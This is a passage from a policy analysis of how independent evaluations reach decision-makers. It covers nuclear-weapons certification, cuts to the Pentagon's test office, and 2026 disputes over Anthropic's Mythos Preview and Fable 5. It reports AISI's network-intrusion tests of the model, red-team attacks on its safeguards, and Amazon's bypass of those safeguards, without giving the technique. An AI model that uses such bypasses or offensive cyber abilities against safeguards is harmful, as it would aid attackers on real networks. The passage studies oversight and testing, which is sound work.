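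Each director must set up a "red team", with experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment. Another provision calls for every laboratory to have full access to all weapons data, so that reviewers can do more than comment on a colleague's conclusions. The government may also appoint a second group of outside experts to make their own calculations about a warhead.

The secretaries of defence and energy must send the reports to the president "without change" by 1 February, though they can add comments. The president must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the officials who wrote the reports must brief the defence committees by the end of March. Under a rule like this, Lund's first recommendation would have reached Moore, along with any comments from Marshall.

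The red teams have less protection. They report to the director whose work they are challenging, and the director's report includes a "concise summary" of their findings. A director could tone down their criticism in that summary, even if nobody alters the report afterwards.

No published study seems to have examined whether these rules make the directors more candid. All the submissions are classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the secretaries or the president wanted to hear. The rules keep superiors from changing a report after a director submits it, but a director who fears the reaction to bad news can soften the report before submitting it. Directors may also have mixed motives, because reporting a problem might bring their laboratory research money, while saying that only an explosion could settle it would cast doubt on the laboratory's methods.

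A director who signs stakes his reputation on his judgement, but reputation encourages honesty most when people can eventually learn who was right. If the weapons are never exploded, nobody may find out that a director was wrong. A long series of reassuring reports could therefore mean that the weapons are sound or that the directors are cautious. An earlier law had an outside panel review the directors' certification each year, which gave Congress a second opinion on the process.

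### The Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, exists because the people who buy weapons may be too optimistic about them. A weapon can meet every technical requirement and still be of little use in combat. Operational testing is meant to find this out, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains. (POGO is the Project on Government Oversight.)

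The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, after the failures of the M16 and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The testing office's director reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress, so the armed services cannot block unfavourable findings from reaching them. In 1986 Congress also gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Military Times.

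On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end its contractor support within seven days. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says a "comprehensive internal review" found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. It says the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

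The office lost between 63 and 76 per cent of its civilian posts, depending on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians before the cut. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89, but the critics' letter cites the same audit for 126 authorised posts. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 civilian posts.

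The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes it no longer oversaw had finished testing or been cancelled, so staff cuts do not account for the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They had also lost access to test data for about two months when a contract stopped. According to the audit, as quoted in the critics' letter, the office's senior civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, and nearly all of the senior civilian posts had gone.

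These staff members know the work best, but they had also just lost many colleagues and could expect to gain from a warning that the office was too small. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon getting past oversight. Hegseth's position also has some force, since troops can die waiting for a better weapon. He said in November 2025 that he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in fighting.

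His case would be easier to judge if the Pentagon released the internal review. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for any analysis behind the cuts, and complained that Congress had received no justification as of May. The review may be sound, but it is a restricted evaluation, and Feldman and March's argument gives a reason to ask whether the review came before the decision or served to justify it.

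In the letter, Warren and Norcross also objected to the removal of the office's annual reports from public view in July 2026. They wrote that the reports were all unclassified, that it was unclear what justified withholding them, and that the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version whenever it restricts a report. The Pentagon said the reports were removed because adversaries might analyse them with AI. But POGO (2026) has put an archive of the reports online, and any adversary could have copied them years ago, so removing the old reports probably does little for security. Restricting future reports would affect both adversaries and the public more.

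Earlier in 2026, defence officials also blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders trying to check the Pentagon's claims about the aircraft no longer have either of the two main public accounts.

Military AI systems may face less independent testing as a result. An AI-enabled weapon in a major programme needs operational testing like any other. But the services can use a faster route for new technology, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on that route. Some staff told GAO they feared that the services would use that route to avoid tests. They singled out a gap in expertise in electronic warfare, and it is less clear whether the office also lacks AI specialists. The critics' letter mentions AI only as something that might take over some of the missing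 staff's duties.

### Signatures, routes and challengers

Three features recur in these organisations, though they do not work equally well everywhere.

| | Challenger | Nuclear weapons | Pentagon test office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signatory | Thiokol's programme manager | Each laboratory director | The office's director |
| Route to the top | Through several managers, any of whom could stop a warning | Reports reach the president unaltered | Direct to the defence secretary and Congress |
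| Standing challenger | None; engineers argued with their own managers | Red teams with experts from other laboratories | The office itself, outside the armed services |

The Challenger case shows that a signature alone is not enough. Kilminster signed for a position that his own engineers opposed, and his signature reassured Lucas. The form might have done more good if it had required him to list the people who disagreed. A protected route would have carried the engineers' warning further, but Moore would still have had to decide whether to believe it. The test office shows that a legally independent challenger still depends on other people for its staff and data.

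Nobody knows how much each feature contributes. The nuclear assessment combines all three, so even clear proof that it worked would not show which one mattered. Congress also tends to create such safeguards after a scandal, when people are already paying more attention, so any later improvement could come from the safeguard or from the added attention. Apart from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India, most of the evidence on evaluators' independence comes from single cases like these.

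The cuts to the test office could eventually allow a better comparison, between weapons that stayed on its list and weapons that came off. But the Pentagon did not choose which weapons to remove at random, and an office that tests less will find fewer faults, so its records could improve even if the weapons got worse. Researchers would need a measure from outside the office, such as failures in service, which may take years to appear.

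## Two AI cases from 2026: Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In spring 2026, officials in London and Washington had only days to respond to claims about Anthropic's AI models. In April the company said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, and British ministers asked businesses to tighten their security. In June it insisted that a related model, Fable 5, was safe, and the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign user.

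### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Their task was to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic was also discussing the model with American officials. Everyone else had to rely on what the company published about it.

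Anthropic included three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed, so outsiders could examine them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. For many of the flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

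A hash is an easy way to make a restricted evaluation more credible, because the evaluator cannot later change its findings without being detected. But until the document is published, readers cannot tell whether the hidden findings are serious, and Anthropic itself chose the three public examples.

Anthropic had withheld the model from general sale, but it planned to charge its partners once they had used $100 million of free credit. The official in the earlier example had doubts about the company's motives, so she raised her estimate of the danger only from 10 to 13 per cent.

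### What AISI found

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results within about a week. In one set of exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

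A harder test used a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a model with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly have finished three. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems there, so the test showed little about its skill with the equipment.

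The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

These tests corroborated part of Anthropic's claim. AISI had built the network and run the attempts itself, so a mistake in the company's own testing would not have affected the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the results had a likelihood ratio of 5. The official's estimate would then rise from 13 to 43 per cent, well above her threshold. Even a modest independent test can matter more than a dramatic announcement from a company with a stake in the matter. But the tests did not show that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software.

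AISI may also have tested a weaker version than the one in use. In May it reported that a newer version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The research group Epoch AI attributes the industrial result to the version Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, and says some evaluators had at first tested an earlier one. If AISI was among them, its April results understated the capabilities of the model dozens of organisations were already using. Officials reading an evaluation should ask which version the evaluator tested.

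### The British letter

On 15 April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they said that AISI had found Mythos to be "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed. They also cited AISI's estimate that the abilities of the leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

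The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber security at their next board meeting, sign up for a free government warning service, and obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic precautions such as updating software and making backups. They said the certificate was neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses to get, and acknowledged that they were recommending the same measures as for traditional threats.

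The ministers did not mention that AISI's networks had lacked defenders. A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services and described the same model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than any other AISI had assessed. AISI had called it "a step up". An executive who read only the ministers' letter could have formed a very different impression from one who read only Ofcom's. But both could look up AISI's results and caveats, which the public could not do with the Iraq estimate in 2002.

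The ministers did not need to be sure of the danger, because precautions this cheap are worth taking against even a very small risk. Ordinary criminals might well pose enough risk to justify them, so even a company that thought Anthropic was exaggerating had reason to comply. The letter is therefore little evidence of how strongly the ministers believed the warning, since they could have sent it while privately doubting most of what Anthropic said.

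It is harder to say whether the ministers asked for enough. AISI had shown that the model could break into weakly defended networks, and basic precautions are a sensible response to that. They help much less against an unknown flaw in well-maintained software, because a company cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. The ministers' advice therefore addressed the part of Anthropic's claim that AISI had corroborated, and largely left the rest to the software makers who had access to the model.

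Governments without their own testing body were in a weaker position. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes panic among foreign governments and businesses, which clamoured for access so they could secure their own software. AISI's published results let these governments compare Anthropic's account with that of an evaluator that did not sell the product. Germany's BSI, for example, could now make this comparison, though it still had no model to test.

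### Whether the claims were exaggerated

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) compiled the public evidence and found that the answer depended on the skill.

Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting a known flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some comparisons used the earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on some tests.

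The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The software library curl was a stricter test, because its maintainers had reportedly searched it with several AI tools already. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

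Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that people would have to fix flaws much faster if such models became widely available. Some of the scores in its index came from the developers' own documents, so this check was not fully independent either. The claim about exploiting flaws has held up best, and it is the one AISI's network tests came closest to examining. The sceptics' suspicion of Anthropic's motives was a good reason to discount the company's word in April, but less so by June, when there was other evidence.

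### Relations before the June order

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Herrera and Nolan trace the quarrel to October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. The Pentagon later wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business.

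Relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic coordinated the release of Mythos Preview with national security agencies. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations for access. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials first threatened export controls over access for an organisation with Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when asked. They also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was urging emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

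Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private groups had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that the testing took thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

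### From a phone call to an order

Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass that day, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources.

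The next day at 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use the models, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

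| | What they had seen | What others told them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its researchers' own results | Possibly, that officials wanted its opinion of the model | Warned Anthropic and the administration |
| Senior officials | Amazon's report | Amazon and others raised concerns; Anthropic said the flaw was narrow | Demanded that the models come down, then restricted them |
| Anthropic | A report it believed was the basis for the order | Spoken evidence, and a letter without specifics | Disputed the danger but complied |
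| Foreign users | Neither the report nor the order's reasons | Public statements and press accounts | Lost access |

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the demand came without any earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. Nobody has published a record of the calls, and both sides had reason to slant their accounts, because hours of persuasion would make the order look like a last resort and a sudden ultimatum would make it look arbitrary.

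### Why officials said they acted

Officials gave several reasons, mostly anonymously. One told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration. A person familiar with the decision said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used the model (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The basis for that suspicion is unclear, according to Financial Express, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it with the company.

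A third reason had little to do with the bypass. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official says the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. An earlier press report, also citing one unnamed official, said a Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems. If that was true, the people who issued the order may have feared a much larger loss than outsiders could see.

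Each reason calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a bypass or remove a suspicious customer, but it could do nothing about weak government computers except wait. Because Lutnick's letter did not specify the concern, the company could not be sure which problem to solve. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. That suggests officials were worried about who could reach the underlying model as well as about Amazon's finding.

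Officials had some reason to take Amazon's warning seriously. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a warning that damaged the company. Calvert argues that an objection from a friendly adviser is especially informative. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one possible jailbreak. If the other callers were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added little evidence.

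Anthropic agreed that the bypass worked, so Amazon's honesty was not really in dispute. They disagreed about what the bypass meant, much as France in 2022 accepted Washington's reports of Russian troop movements but did not accept that Putin would invade.

### The company's reply and the outside experts

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the results of the bypass as minor and said that other public models could produce them. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged a result more directly useful to an attacker than anything in the first statement, but said that every other model Anthropic had tested could match it.

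If so, Amazon's results were weak evidence that the bypass gave access to the model's dangerous abilities. If, for example, a serious bypass would always produce such results and a minor one would produce them 80 per cent of the time, seeing them would raise the probability of a serious bypass from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent. Officials needed to know what Fable 5 could do with the bypass that cheaper models could not.

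Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, because it was preparing to go public and had just lost its best products. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, and that the model had given the kind of help that defenders need. Anthropic had given her the report, and was free to choose a reader it expected to be sympathetic.

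A group of security experts also protested in an open letter, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. They agreed that the bypass worked on other models, and warned that removing a model so useful for security was itself dangerous. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, criticised the order's breadth in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. He said the order stopped even Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from doing research. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the government was using powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Goodrich and Bullock object to the government's response, so both could be right even if the bypass was serious.

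The government's best argument is probably that Amazon had got past some safeguards within three days of the launch. Even if that bypass was harmless, it was some evidence that somebody else might soon find a worse one. Anthropic's comparison does not answer this argument. Anthropic itself had said that a universal jailbreak would probably turn up eventually, and it relied on monitoring and further layers of defence to limit the damage. Officials who distrusted the company had less reason to be reassured by that.

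Anthropic's warnings had probably made its position harder. It had spent two months telling governments that models of this class could cause severe damage in the wrong hands. An official who believed that in April would be alarmed in June to hear that someone had bypassed the safeguards, and would need good evidence before accepting that this particular failure did not matter.

### Whether anyone asked the testers

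The Commerce Department had its own specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. They were well placed to compare Amazon's results with what other models could do. It is still unclear whether anyone asked them to make that comparison before the order went out.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, faced questions about this in Congress. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He also said the government independently assesses leading models.

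All of that could be true even if CAISI never saw Amazon's report before the order. CAISI might have tested Fable 5 before the launch, and Kessler's bureau might have used that work to judge the general risk. Any assessment of the bypass would have had to be quick, because only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter. Managers at NASA and Thiokol also reached a decision within hours in 1986, and the senior people did not hear from the engineers. But nobody has shown that CAISI's staff objected to the June order, or that officials kept them out of the decision.

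Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker. But this is a company's summary of a government test that outsiders cannot read, and even a very strong safeguard can have the flaw that Amazon found.

### How the order ended

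On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

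Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement still inconveniences users. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power to help with the tests.

The company began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft considers how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still need to do, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when neither side could point to an agreed standard for a recall. But governments may use the scale to judge the companies that are helping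 to write it, so officials will need to check it.

The withdrawal of the order does not show who was right. Officials could say that the order had forced Anthropic to repair the flaw and cooperate, while Anthropic could say that the government had restored essentially the same model once somebody examined the evidence. The timing also fits the aim of the official who wanted a few weeks to strengthen government systems. In a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" suggests that the model needed government permission, although an executive order had made testing voluntary less than two weeks before the ban.

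### What separates the two cases

British ministers had results from their own testers, who published an outline of their methods and said what they had not tested. The ministers asked for precautions that would be worthwhile even if the warning was wrong. American officials had an unpublished report from a private company, and they may also have had secret evidence. They shut down a product that, according to its maker, hundreds of millions of people had access to. On the evidence outsiders can see, the American decision had weaker support than the British one. Under the action threshold, it needed stronger support, because it would do more harm if the warning was wrong.

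Officials were willing to restrict even a company they got on with. The government asked OpenAI, whose chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month, to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The administration's feud with Anthropic may therefore have affected how officials restricted that company, with an order instead of a request, more than whether they did. Distrust may also explain why Anthropic's reassurances had so little effect. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages".

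This comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the two cases differed in many other ways. The countries had different powers, and only a few dozen organisations had access to Mythos Preview when the British wrote their letter, while Fable 5 was already public. A fairer comparison would be between the June order and the same government's response to a similar bypass in another company's model.

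The press accounts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several outlets relayed the same stories from Politico and The Wall Street Journal. Most of the people quoted about the June calls were unnamed and had a position to defend. Dates, published letters and test results are fairly reliable, but claims about what officials believed are much less so. CAISI's files would help most, because they would show whether its testers had Amazon's report before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

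## The record of classified AI testing in the United States

Ten days before it cut off foreign access to Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered its agencies to set up a regular procedure for testing such models. Companies began submitting models that summer. By November the agencies had not published the rules or any results.

### The order, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

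The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could decline to tell a company how its own model performed. The order does not provide for telling Congress, the states, allies or the public.

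Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The public may wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access comes after the government's.

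An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump called off the signing, saying he did not want anything to hinder the American lead over China. David Sacks, who had reportedly led opposition to that draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". He is right that the NSA does not need a company's consent to label its model as covered. It would probably need the company's help to test an unreleased model, though, so an unwilling developer might avoid the label until the model is released.

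The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". Section 3 gives nobody the power to delay such a model's release. But the government soon used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, so a company that is asked to wait has reason to agree. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

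### From public reports to withheld records

Until June, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published some of its findings about AI models. That month, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing while the government carried out the order, but it continued testing models internally. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

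Secrecy may not have been the only motive. According to the same report, some officials thought that Cairncross wanted more control over testing and that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The pause also outlasted its stated reason, since the order's deadline for the benchmark and framework was 1 August and the centre was still not publishing in November.

*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework exempts open models, which anyone can download. If so, the exemption is a serious gap, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

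That day, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk. They also asked for a framework set out in law.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, and that the framework itself appears to be unclassified because officials had reportedly said so and had shared it with companies. In a comment quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a White House spokesperson did not claim that the framework was classified: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going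 to broadcast them".

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The reply included an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes.

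| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber information; privileged communications |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

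The national security exemption applies only to classified information, so the government is now saying that at least part of the framework is classified. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark. There could be an innocent explanation, for example if the seven pages state the threshold. But the government also says it cannot release any meaningful portion of them, and a document that explains a voluntary procedure to companies probably contains some harmless sentences. A judge can read withheld records in private and decide whether the claim holds, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it.

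Despite the refusal, the index shows that the earliest message came more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The messages concern access to "a covered model", which suggests that by September officials had treated at least one model as covered, although the index does not name it.

### The testing centre and the White House

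By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

CAISI was already weak. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was running both. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

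Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's findings by altering or muting them to suit the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. A tester who has seen two directors leave in a year may also soften a finding without being asked.

Others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money by working closer to the president. They have a point, because good tests are of little use if nobody consults them, and testers who regularly spoke to the White House would be harder to overlook. It is still unclear whether anyone asked CAISI about Amazon's bypass before the June order against Fable 5.

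The arrangement could make CAISSI both more influential and less independent. Its work might reach the president more often but contain less that he did not want to hear. If the centre still published its reports, outsiders could compare those from before and after the change to see whether it had become gentler on favoured companies. Because it does not, they cannot tell whether the change had either effect.

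### What each group has to decide

Congress has to judge whether voluntary testing is enough. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short. To tell whether any of this has happened, Congress would need to know which companies took part and what the criteria are. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order does not require a summary for Congress or give congressional auditors a role. Classified briefings could give some members part of this information, but only if the administration chooses to hold them.

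State legislators had less information. In August, California was considering SB 813, a bill to create a commission that would approve independent bodies to test AI systems. Josh Becker, a state senator who supported the bill, wrote in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), a statement for the Protect Democracy lawsuit, that legislators had to vote without being able to read the federal standards. They could not tell whether the state's standards would repeat, complement or contradict the federal ones. They also worried that federal officials might later claim that federal policy overrode the state's law. California could let the new commission adjust the state's standards later, but the commission would still need to see the federal ones to do that.

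Developers must plan launches without knowing the threshold. Large companies that submit models may learn how their models performed, but Hickok argues that smaller companies and academic researchers have no chance to, so they cannot tell whether the government applies the threshold consistently.

Buyers may not learn whether a product was reviewed. They also have to guess how likely the government is to cut off access, as it did with Fable 5. Suppose a firm would lose $10 million if it suddenly lost access to its main model, and could keep a second supplier ready for $1 million. The second supplier is worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off is above 10 per cent, but the firm cannot estimate that chance well without knowing what leads the government to act. The five senators warned that such uncertainty could push customers towards Chinese models.

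Two business people gave statements for the lawsuit. Tom Chavez (*Declaration of Tom Chavez*, 2026) founds and invests in AI companies. Arthur Rothrock (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026) runs Legion LegalTech, which builds AI software for litigators. Legion had sued the government 11 days after the Fable 5 order. Protect Democracy says investors and businesses are making irreversible commitments under rules they cannot see. Both men would benefit from clearer rules, but so would their competitors.

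Buyers also received a new government assessment without the evidence behind it. American AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on the security of encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. After a White House meeting with six technology companies, officials and companies reaffirmed the government's view that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the White House statement. The companies' agreement is weak evidence, since they would be among the first to suffer if customers panicked. A bank deciding how fast to replace its encryption also needs to know what "immediate" means, because replacing it can take years.

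The companies promised at the same meeting to hire outside auditors by 31 December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that they also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to check whether they have kept their commitments under September's voluntary accord.

### Allies without the model

Britain had been better placed than other allies because AISI could test many American models itself. But on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, although similar American bodies had it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

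Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

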